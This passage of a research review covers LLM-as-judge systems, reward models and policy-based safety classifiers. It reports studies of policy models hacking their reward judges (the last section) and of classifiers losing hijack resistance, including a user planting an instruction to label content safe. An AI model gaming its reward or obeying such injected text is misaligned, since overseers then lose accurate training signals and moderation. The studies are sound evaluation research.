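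Take just two attributes for the infidelity pair, directness and caution, and set b to 0. Response A is more direct, so d₁ = +1, and response B is more cautious, so d₂ = −1. With invented weights, two judges could reach opposite verdicts:

| Judge | Weight on directness | Weight on caution | Sum | Probability of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.5 = +0.7 | 0.67 |
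| Second judge | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7 | 0.33 |

The real weights look like stable traits of each judge. For each judge, weights fitted separately on two halves of the data nearly matched, with reliabilities between 0.91 and 0.99. Weights from different judges had an average correlation of only 0.61. That correlation was 0.58 when the researchers fitted every judge's weights to the same majority answers about the attributes, so the differences don't come only from judges describing the responses differently. For example, Gemma-3-27B weighted empathy above a correct final answer, while Gemma-4-31B weighted instruction following above it.

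It is less clear how much of the disagreement comes from judges weighing attributes differently. When two judges had both answered at least 20 attributes consistently and agreed on all of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. But the 14.5% fell to 7.5% with a minimum of 40 shared attributes. Some of the apparent differences in weighing may therefore be differences in what the judges noticed that were not covered by the shorter list, although pairs with 40 clear differences may also be easier to judge.

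Another experiment also suggests that judges differ in their answers about the attributes, not only in how they weight them. The fitted model predicted a judge's verdicts correctly 82.2% of the time. Replacing the judge's weights with those of Qwen3.5-27B lowered this to 79.9%, while replacing its answers about the attributes lowered it to 73.9%. The two replacements change different amounts of information, so they can't show whether the weights or the answers matter more.

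### Fine-tuning, rubrics and reweighting

The researchers also tested replacing a judge's estimated weights, which the paper calls reweighting. They kept the judge's answers about the attributes and fit new weights to the reference labels for each data source. They compared reweighting with two more familiar methods on the same four models and the same 11,765 test pairs. These were supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters, and a rubric made up of the six attributes with the largest weights.

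| Method | Qwen3.5-4B (%) | Qwen3.5-9B (%) | Qwen3.5-27B (%) | Llama-4-Scout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.8 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Fine-tuning, 256 labels per source | 65.7 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 64.8 |
| Reweighting, 256 labels per source | 67.8 | 70.8 | 72.5 | 70.2 |
| Fine-tuning, all labels | 72.9 | 73.5 | 75.7 | 68.5 |
| Reweighting, all labels | 69.5 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 72.0 |
| Rubric of six attributes | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.3 | 68.1 |
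| Reweighting of the same six attributes | 68.6 | 70.9 | 73.3 | 70.7 |

With 256 labels per source (4,352 in total), reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four models, and fine-tuning made two of them slightly worse. With all 35,156 labels, fine-tuning did better on three of the four. This makes sense because reweighting learns only 87 weights and a constant for each source, while fine-tuning can also change what the judge detects but needs far more examples to do so.

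These results are some of the cleanest evidence on whether training helps with contested preferences, because they compare each model before and after fine-tuning. Every model improved by 1.6 to 9.2 points when trained on all the labels. Within the Qwen family, the smallest model gained the most and the largest gained the least, so training may add less to a frontier model. The training and test pairs came from the same 17 sources, so the experiment didn't test whether the gains carry over to another group's preferences. The researchers also ran each fine-tuning only once.

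The rubric raised accuracy by 1.2 to 3.0 points. Reweighting the same six attributes beat the rubric on three models and was 0.07 points behind on the fourth. Reweighting is a reasonable option for a client with a few hundred labelled cases, and the weights are easy to inspect. A client without labels can still write a rubric. Reweighting is expensive to run, though, because asking about all 87 attributes in both orders takes 174 calls per pair, and asking about six takes 12.

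Across all 21 models, reweighting with all the labels raised average accuracy from 66.5% to 72.0%. Much of the gain came from RM-Bench, where accuracy rose from 65% to 94%. The researchers had used only RM-Bench pairs with a plain correct response and an elaborate wrong one, so the new weights could succeed by penalising length and formatting alone. Without RM-Bench, the average gain was 4.0 points. Reweighting lowered accuracy on JudgeBench, whose questions have right or wrong answers. The largest model, Kimi-K3, fell from 93.5% to 80.5% on that benchmark.

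The best evidence on value-laden judgment probably comes from the helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, where average accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 63.5%. Disagreement among annotators may keep any judge from doing much better.

The right weights also depend on whose labels the developer uses. Picking the longer response matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, an AI-labelled dataset, but only 27% in one of the benchmarks, so no single weight on verbosity could suit both. Even one set of weights per source is too simple for many moral standards, because the right weights depend on the case. A counselling service, for example, may want caution when somebody's secret is at stake and directness when somebody is in danger.

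### Judging for a person with different values

A judge that serves many people needs to follow the values of whichever person it is judging for. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with profiles from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. Ten of the survey's questions place each respondent on two scales. One runs from traditional to secular values. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, which put more emphasis on quality of life and participation.

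The researchers identified 18 combinations of values among about 94,000 respondents and chose one respondent for each. They turned about 200 of each chosen respondent's answers into sentences such as "God is not important in my life". They then combined each set of values with 16 invented sets of style preferences, covering length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to make 288 profiles.

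The dataset matches 24 survey questions with questions that people had asked chatbots, such as "Should I believe in God?" For each chatbot question, GPT-4o wrote two answers that reflected opposite survey responses without mentioning the survey, then rewrote them in contrasting styles. The judge received a person's profile, a question and two answers, and had to pick the answer that suited that person. The full set has 165,888 comparisons.

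Giving the best judge a full profile raised its accuracy from 42% to about 75%. When the profile contained only the relevant statements, accuracy was above 99%. That gap somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the test included only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just the relevant statements. It still shows that judges often fail to find or use the one statement that matters among 200. A company that pastes a long policy into a judge's prompt may have the same problem, and could try selecting the relevant rules first.

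The study compared four prompted models (GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking turned off, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B) with two trained scalar reward models from Skywork, each with 8 billion parameters. Information about values helped the prompted models more than information about style, while the scalar models did better on style.

Written reasoning may explain part of this difference, since scalar models can't use it. Asking for reasoning added 5 to 6 points for GPT-4.1 Mini and 2 to 4 for Qwen when the judge had to follow values, but it didn't help Llama or Gemini. In one case, GPT-4.1 Mini picked an answer that affirmed faith for a person who had said God was not important to them. When told to reason step by step, it found that statement in the profile and picked the other answer.

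Ghate and colleagues compared scalar scores with written verdicts. Their results don't apply to trained and untrained judges in general, because they didn't test a fine-tuned judge that writes critiques. Their prompted models were also small or restricted versions, well below today's frontier models.

### The judges' own leanings

Without a profile, all six models leaned towards secular answers. They tended to favour responses that treated God as unimportant, expressed little national pride and didn't call for more respect for authority. They differed on abortion, homosexuality and whether most people can be trusted. Ghate and colleagues put 41% of the survey's respondents in the traditional and survival group and 29% in the secular and self-expression group, so the models' defaults suit the smaller group.

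The leaning had much less effect once the judge had a profile. Accuracy was only 1 or 2 points higher for secular people than for traditional ones. This suggests that a judge's defaults matter most when nobody tells it whose values to apply. Some of the leaning may also be a preference for neutral answers, because the two answers in a pair weren't always opposites. On abortion, for example, one was sometimes just more neutral than the other.

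### When style and values conflict

Ghate and colleagues also gave the judges pairs where one answer matched only the person's values and the other matched only their preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the judges chose the style match about twice as often as the values match. The average gap was 33 percentage points, and it reached 47 for one of the Skywork models.

Suppose a user values honesty between friends and likes short answers. A judge with this tendency might prefer a short answer that advises keeping quiet over a long one that advises telling the friend the truth. Most people would probably say the judge should rank them the other way.

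The length of the profiles doesn't explain the result, because the judge still favored style when the researchers repeated the test with four statements about values and four about style. A better explanation may be that the style differences were easier to see. The rewriting prompts asked for the greatest possible contrast, and verbose answers averaged 218 words while concise ones averaged 49. The values were only implied, and sometimes they differed only slightly. A judge that weighed both equally could still follow the clearer difference. Telling the judge which to put first improved accuracy, so it is worth saying in the prompt that values take priority over style.

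*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency when models had to infer a person's values from examples. Nine prompted language models saw 5, 20 or 40 choices by one user, in which a value and a surface feature always appeared together. The values, such as justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, came from lists by the philosopher W. D. Ross and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The surface features included formal or informal language.

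In a version about infidelity, the user would always choose formal answers that favour honesty over informal answers that favour privacy. The test then offers an informal answer that favours honesty and a formal one that favours privacy. A model picks the informal answer if it has learned the user's preference for honesty, and the formal one if it has learned to favour formality instead.

On average, the models followed the underlying value only 30% of the time, and none reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the value helped a little, but they still did so less than half the time.

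Both explanations fit the examples equally well, so the models weren't making a logical mistake. A user might also care a good deal about some of the surface features, such as whether a software tool adapts to the person using it. But people who rated the values and features mostly agreed on which were deep and which were shallow, so the models' guesses seem to differ from what most people would intend.

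This matters for anyone who steers a prompted judge with worked examples instead of a written rule. It applies to trained judges only by analogy, because the models learned from examples in the prompt, without changes to their weights. But preference data can contain the same kind of ambiguity, and the stray formatting marker in the Skywork dataset was an extreme case. A developer who wants a judge to learn a counselling service's rule about secrets would do well to include long, short, warm and formal responses among both those that follow the rule and those that break it, so that the judge can't get the labels right by learning a style.

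### Moral norms and stereotypes in reward models

In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) turned existing datasets on safety, ethics and stereotypes into pairs of responses. They tested 27 models on these pairs and studied five trained scalar reward models in detail. The table gives accuracy in per cent and each model's published RewardBench score.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Safety | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
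|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.0 | 88.3 | 89.8 | 70.3 |
| Skywork, 8B | 92.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 71.8 |
| ArmoRM, 8B | 90.5 | 84.8 | 89.8 | 73.8 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 87.6 | 87.9 | 88.0 | 75.1 |
| Eurus-RM, 7B | 83.2 | 84.0 | 95.1 | 72.1 |

Moral Stories pairs an action that follows an everyday social norm with one that breaks it, and the researchers didn't tell the models which norm applied. The five reward models picked the acceptable action about nine times in ten, so reward models can recognise ordinary norms without a rubric. Eurus-RM scored highest on Moral Stories despite scoring lowest of the five on RewardBench, so the general benchmark was a poor guide to which model would do best on this test.

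The ETHICS scores are much less trustworthy because they depend heavily on how the researchers worded the prompt. On short cases about everyday morality, INF-ORM preferred the acceptable action 39.4% of the time with the standard template and 99.6% of the time with a prompt that explained what to look for. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that the model has bad moral judgment, and two models' moral scores can be compared only if the prompts match.

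The results on fairness are more worrying. In the safety data, four of the five models were least accurate on discrimination, scoring between 76% and 86%, compared with above 90% on requests for hazardous information. In a separate test, leading models tended to avoid stereotypes about race and religion but prefer them for gender and occupation. These opposite tendencies cancelled out in the overall average, so some biased models looked neutral.

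Across 24 models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better on the labelled safety and moral questions (rank correlation 0.80). The correlation with avoiding stereotypes was 0.56 for race and 0.52 for religion, but −0.37 for gender. Choosing a reward model by its general score may therefore improve accuracy on moral questions without reducing gender bias.

Another version of the test paired each stereotypical sentence with one unrelated to the context. Four of the five models preferred the stereotypical sentence in 87% to 95% of these pairs. A model could score better on bias by choosing the unrelated sentence, but it would be a worse judge.

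Reward models with much the same purpose can therefore have different social preferences. Christian, Kirk and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). They used ten open reward models to score every possible one-token response to value-laden questions. Models trained for similar goals ranked the responses quite differently. One-token responses are very different from real advice, but they let researchers check all of them instead of a sample.

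Neither study compared trained models with prompted frontier judges, and most labels in the moral datasets reflect norms that few people dispute. The studies are better evidence about differences among trained reward models than about whether training improves moral judgment. They give developers good reason to test a reward model on the groups and moral questions that matter for its use, even if it ranks first on a general benchmark.

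## Classifiers that reason from a written safety policy

Companies that moderate content for large numbers of people usually write a safety policy that states what content they allow and prohibit, rather than leave questions about discrimination or self-harm to a model's defaults. They then use a classifier to apply the policy. A safety classifier is therefore a judge with a written standard, which makes it easier to test whether training helps it follow that standard.

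### Supplying the policy with the content

Developers usually build a safety classifier by labeling thousands of examples under a policy and training a model on the labels. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out, such a classifier never receives the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and changing a rule means retraining the classifier.

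OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, receives the policy in its prompt along with the content to be judged, reasons in writing, and then gives a verdict. A counselling service, for example, might have a rule against pressing users to disclose secrets. If it later made an exception for secrets that endanger somebody's health, it would only have to edit the prompt. General reward models trained on written principles work in much the same way, but a safety policy is usually longer and has definitions and exceptions.

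Gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with 120 and 20 billion parameters, each fine-tuned from the gpt-oss model of the same size. It is an open version of Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgment matched a human expert's. Users can read gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning, but OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that it may contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy in the prompt. A reviewer should therefore check any rule cited in the reasoning against the policy itself.

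### The same test with and without training

The report compares the trained models with their own base models and with gpt-5-thinking, a larger general model. In the main test, each model labels a text under several policies at once and gets credit only if every label matches the reference.

This measure is strict because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If there were five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 90% of the time on each policy would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). OpenAI doesn't give the actual number of policies. The other two columns give F1 on public datasets.

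| Model | All policies right (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1, %) | ToxicChat (F1, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (base) | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b (base) | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking, prompted | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Training raised the score on the main test by 11.5 points for the smaller model and 13.8 for the larger one. The two base models scored almost the same, so training made far more difference here than size. It also brought the smaller model, which has 20 billion parameters, level with gpt-5-thinking. I wouldn't treat its 0.4-point lead as meaningful, because OpenAI doesn't report how many texts the test contains.

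The strict scoring makes the improvement look larger than it would if each policy were scored separately. With five policies, and assuming independent errors, 32.5% corresponds to 80% accuracy on each policy and 46.3% to 86%. On the public datasets, training added between 2.5 and 4.2 points. gpt-5-thinking beat both trained models on ToxicChat.

OpenAI also wrote the policies and supplied the reference labels for the main test, and it doesn't say whether it trained the models on the same policies. The results are good evidence that training helps a model apply OpenAI's policies, but weaker evidence that it helps with other organizations' policies.

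### Did the training narrow the models?

OpenAI doesn't recommend using gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, but it tested the models in that role because anyone can download them. Several of these tests check whether a model obeys the system's or developer's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. Scores are percentages, before and after the safety training:

| Test | 120b | 20b |
|---|---|---|
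| Resisting a user's attempt to hijack it | 78.0 → 72.8 | 63.9 → 51.2 |
| Withholding a phrase the system message forbids | 91.2 → 80.7 | 79.3 → 64.2 |
| Withholding a phrase the developer forbids | 90.9 → 78.9 | 66.1 → 43.9 |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 → 99.3 | 88.1 → 86.7 |
| General knowledge in 14 languages | 81.3 → 80.9 | 75.7 → 76.8 |
| Bias test, ambiguous questions | 87 → 93 | 79 → 91 |
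| Bias test, questions with enough information | 90 → 95 | 89 → 93 |

The training made the models worse at keeping to an instruction when a user pushed against it, but they kept their general knowledge and improved on BBQ, a bias test. In some BBQ questions, the text doesn't reveal which person did something, so the right answer is that one can't tell. Practice at sticking to a supplied text may well help with these questions.

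The losses could matter for classification too. A user who knows that a classifier will read a message can add an instruction to label it safe. A model that is easier to hijack in conversation might also be easier to fool this way. OpenAI didn't test that, and it says more research is needed to explain the losses.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (*LPG*, 2026) looked for narrowing in the task itself. They took conversations that broke a rule in a supplied list, deleted only that rule, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. DynaGuard-8B, a classifier trained to apply user-written rules, changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, or 82% when Qwen reasoned first. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning version of Qwen stayed at about 77%.

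Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning weakened DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies. The comparison with the reasoning version of Qwen is the more convincing one because the two models had nearly the same F1 with the full list of rules (55.1% and 56.6%). Without reasoning, Qwen's F1 was only 26.9%, so it may have output "safe" mainly because it rarely flagged anything. However, Li and colleagues didn't test DynaGuard's own base model, and the lack of reasoning may explain more of the gap than the fine-tuning does. The experiment does show that a classifier can score well on a policy test while making little use of the rule that should decide the case.

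### Unfamiliar policies

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test on new policies. It has 3,000 policies written for 1,000 conversations, at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each rule applies independently. The second adds exceptions and conditions, such as a rule that lifts a duty of secrecy when somebody's health is at risk. The third rewrites the policy with invented concepts, so that a model can't rely on what it has already learned about safety. The model has to list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven out of 16 to 33.

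| Model and method | Separate rules (%) | Exceptions and conditions (%) | Invented concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |

With the whole policy in its prompt, the trained classifier almost never got the second level right. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when the researchers asked about one rule at a time and supplied the related exceptions and conditions. The classifier can evidently apply most individual rules but has trouble tracking how roughly 29 of them interact. A company with a complicated policy could split it up the same way, which would take one call per rule.

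The frontier models were well ahead on whole policies. Zhang and colleagues didn't test gpt-oss-safeguard's base model, so this gap doesn't show whether training made it worse at them. Language models, including earlier GPT and Claude models, wrote the policies and decided the labels, which may have favoured GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they sampled. There is no human baseline, so nobody knows how a trained moderator would do on the hardest level.

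*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) did compare gpt-oss-safeguard-20b with its base model, gpt-oss-20b. On 100 Wikipedia edits, the trained model identified vandalism with 90% accuracy and the base model with 86%. Vandalism is far from the usual safety categories, so it is encouraging that training didn't hurt accuracy there, but the four-edit difference could easily be chance. Across eight safety datasets, the base model with an ordinary judging prompt averaged 83% and the trained model 82%.

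A classifier also needs subject knowledge to apply a policy. It can't enforce a ban on dangerous engineering advice, for example, unless it recognises which advice is dangerous. *SafePro* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gave gpt-oss-safeguard-20b a policy written for the test, but general models prompted as judges were still much more accurate at spotting unsafe instructions. *SafePro* attributes the gap to safeguard models' lack of specialist knowledge.

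None of these text benchmarks tests a model on the same content under two opposing policies. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) does this for images and scores models on whether their decision changes when the policy does.

### When a dedicated classifier does better

OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) provides a recent example. Its classifier learned a single policy with 14 harm categories from about 60,000 labelled records and another 107,000 scored by a larger model. It takes no policy as input and produces no written reasoning. The other models in the table received the same policy in their prompts.

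| Classifier | Requests, own test (F1, %) | Responses, own test (F1, %) | Public request sets (F1, %) | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 89.0 | 94.1 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 76.5 | 67.9 | 88.6 | 3.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 74.7 | 64.7 | 86.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, prompted | 88.5 | 80.3 | 94.0 | 5.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash, prompted | 87.7 | 81.3 | 94.2 | 10.0 |

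The developers built the first test themselves, so the public sets are the fairer comparison. On those, the dedicated classifier only matches the two prompted general models, DeepSeek and GLM, but it costs far less to run. The comparison still slightly favours the general models, because both were used to help choose which public items to keep. Both also beat gpt-oss-safeguard on all three measures, so training a model to follow policies doesn't guarantee an advantage over newer and larger models without that training. The study includes no closed frontier model.

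A dedicated classifier also makes it easier to control false alarms. When each model was limited to flagging at most 5% of safe responses, Iris Content Guard caught 93.2% of harmful responses and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught 35.4%. Reasoning models tend to rate responses as either almost certainly safe or almost certainly harmful, so raising the threshold to remove false alarms also discards many real violations.

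Training for a single rule can work with much less data. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) fine-tuned small models on synthetic examples of one rule each, such as a ban on disclosing employees' GPS locations. On four sets of 112 to 200 human-curated cases, training raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's average from 53% to 89%. GPT-5-mini averaged 87% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 82%. Mazza and Levi work for a company, Plurai, and the sets are small, but a 36-point gain on the same base model is hard to dismiss. Training a model this narrowly is sensible for a rule that rarely changes.

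### Fast classifiers first

OpenAI combines the two kinds of classifier. Small, fast classifiers first pick out content on subjects such as biology and self-harm, and Safety Reasoner then checks it against a detailed policy. CascadedEval instead forwards cases in which the first judge has low confidence.

The first stage should flag generously, because the reasoner can clear harmless messages but can't catch violations it never receives. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 of a million messages break the policy, and the fast classifier flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. The reasoner then has to process 59,000 messages, about 6% of the total, and never receives 500 of the violations. If it detects 90% of the violations it does receive, the system catches 8,550 of the 10,000. Similarly, editing the reasoner's policy to cover a new subject won't help much until the first stage also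 flags that subject.

For image generation and the video generator Sora 2, Safety Reasoner evaluates outputs step by step and can block them while they are being made. In other cases it runs in the background, so the user doesn't have to wait. OpenAI often launches a model under strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing power.

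### Following a policy and having a good one

All these tests measure whether a classifier applies a policy correctly, not whether the policy is right. When Ovalle and colleagues prepared the public datasets, they removed every item whose label conflicted with their policy according to both DeepSeek and GLM. This removed 16% of all requests and 42% of those from HarmBench, a well-known safety benchmark. Most of the removed requests were labeled "harmful". Iris Content Guard's average F1 on requests then rose from 81.6% to 94.1%, although the classifier hadn't changed. The higher figure is a better measure of how well the classifier follows its policy, but it doesn't show whether the policy or the original labels were right about the removed items.

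A written policy at least lets people see and dispute where the line is drawn. It also lets a developer use a policy that someone else wrote. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard, and a developer who uses them adopts OpenAI's view of what is suitable for teenagers.

Suleymanov and colleagues warn that a model that follows its rules to the letter is only as good as those rules, and that broad rules could lead to automated over-censorship. The counselling service's ban on pressing for disclosure is reasonable when the secret is an affair. But if the secret is that the friend's partner plans to hurt her, the same rule would block a reply urging the user to warn her, and a classifier that applied the rule more accurately would block more of these replies.

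## What happens when models are trained against these judges

In most of the tests so far, judges scored responses collected beforehand. When a judge supplies the reward for training, its scores also affect which responses it receives next, because the policy model learns to produce more of whatever scored well. A judge can therefore do well on a fixed set of responses and still be a poor reward.

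### Errors that a policy model can repeat

A judge of personal advice might be right about nearly every response but give top marks to the one in 200 that sounds certain about facts the user never supplied. On a fixed test, this flaw would lower the judge's accuracy by at most half a percentage point. In training, a policy model that writes eight responses to each of 1,000 questions per step would produce about 40 such responses, and most of them would score higher than the other responses to the same question. They would become more common at the next step, and eventually the flaw can dominate training.

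A policy model can learn to cater to the preferences of the judge that trains it, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) defines as reward hacking. The usual sign is that the training judge's scores keep rising while scores from a better standard don't. That standard is often a stronger model from another family, though *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that this isn't ground truth either.

Random errors do much less harm. If a judge accepts bad responses at a rate a and rejects good ones at a rate b, regardless of what else is in them, the average reward for a good response exceeds that for a bad one by

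J = 1 − a − b.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7, so the policy model still learns in the right direction, but more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one of them, flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered a model's final maths score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But J is a poor guide to the effect of errors that depend on some feature of the response, because the policy model can learn to produce that feature. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a policy model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish exploitable errors from other errors.

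Maths problems have known answers, so researchers can measure the effect without relying on another model's opinion. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small policy models on grade-school problems, using prompted judges that had to decide whether a solution was correct without the reference answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of the smaller policy model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, acceptance rose from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. The larger judge still accepted at least one wrong solution, which was correct until its last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

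As a control, Wang rewarded the models for correct answers instead. The larger policy model's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, but the smaller one's didn't clearly improve. The judges therefore aren't the only reason the smaller model failed to improve, although they are probably why it got worse. All the judges had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results may not apply to frontier models.

### Imitating gpt-oss-120b

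Contested questions have no answer key, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the standard in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They prompted it to score responses to a wide range of instructions on a scale of 0 to 9. The prompt ranked instruction-following above qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness.

The judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 164,000 examples to imitate these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its score, then had a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded scores close to gpt-oss-120b's.

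The researchers then used GRPO to train three policy models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on each judge's expected scores. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps and used instructions the judges hadn't seen. gpt-oss-120b then scored the policy models' responses to 1,000 further instructions. The table compares each judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on fixed examples (100 is perfect and 0 is chance) with the scores gpt-oss-120b gave the policy models trained against that judge.

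| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement on fixed examples | Policy models' scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
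| Qwen3-8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Fine-tuning brought the reasoning and non-reasoning judges close together on fixed examples. The 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge had an agreement of only 41.7 before fine-tuning, but slightly outscored the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge afterwards. Anyone choosing between them by agreement would have picked the non-reasoning judge, even though it was a much worse training reward according to gpt-oss-120b's scores.

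Most policy models trained against non-reasoning judges eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. A larger judge delayed the fall in these scores and raised their peak, but didn't prevent the hacking. A penalty for moving away from the original model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

With the two reasoning judges that had copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the standard's scores rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, was less successful, and the policy models trained against it still eventually got worse.

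Copying the standard's reasoning was essential. Judges that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone had only slightly lower agreement, but policy models trained against them hacked the reward much like those trained against non-reasoning judges. Judges that copied shorter reasoning, writing about 43 or 200 tokens per verdict, also produced weaker policy models, on average, than one that wrote about 980.

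gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each instruction, and the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge used these rubrics both in its own training and when scoring the policy models. Its agreement rose by about two points, to the highest in the table, but the reward hacking continued. A rubric apparently conveys less about how the standard evaluates responses than the standard's full reasoning does.

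A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same pattern. Their accuracy on fixed pairs was 90.0% without reasoning and 94.8% with it, and only training against the reasoning judge led to high scores from gpt-oss-120b. Pairwise training took about six times as long because the judge had to compare every response with the others in its group.

### When the standard can be fooled

The high scores came partly from outputs that exploited the judges, including the prompted judges gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

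A non-reasoning judge has errors that gpt-oss-120b, the standard, doesn't share. When a policy model exploits them, its scores from the standard fall, which reveals the hacking. A judge that has copied the standard's reasoning may also have copied its weaknesses. If so, a policy model that exploits the judge also exploits the standard, and both scores rise, so comparing the two kinds of judge can miss the hacking.

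Another possible explanation is that the reasoning judges were harder to fool, so the policy models had to find outputs that larger models also rated highly. GPT-4.1's verdicts fit this explanation better, because none of the judges had trained on its reasoning. Liu and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, because language models supplied all the scores. Human ratings of the same outputs would at least have shown whether the policy models had improved.

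Scoring judges by their agreement with a fallible standard favours those that imitate it, even without any exploitation. Using GPT-4o's verdicts both to train and to score small rubric judges had the same problem. If gpt-oss-120b is wrong in 10% of yes-or-no cases, a perfect copy agrees with it 100% of the time but is right only 90% of the time. A prompted frontier judge that is right 95% of the time agrees with it at most 95% of the time, and only 85% if all the judge's errors fall on cases that gpt-oss-120b gets right.

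The study includes one comparison between a trained and a prompted judge with the same base model. When the researchers used the original Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge, its own scores for the policy models rose quickly, but gpt-oss-120b's scores improved only a little. They conclude that the fine-tuned version owed its success to training on gpt-oss-120b's judgments. That is convincing if success means high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the judge by any other standard. The study also has no run in which gpt-oss-120b itself supplied the reward, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuned judge was better or worse for training than gpt-oss-120b would have been.

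In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policy models directly against gpt-oss-120b, using rubrics for medical and science questions. For comparison, they also trained against a weaker prompted judge, GPT-4o-mini, and they checked both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which a policy model had just started to get credit and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

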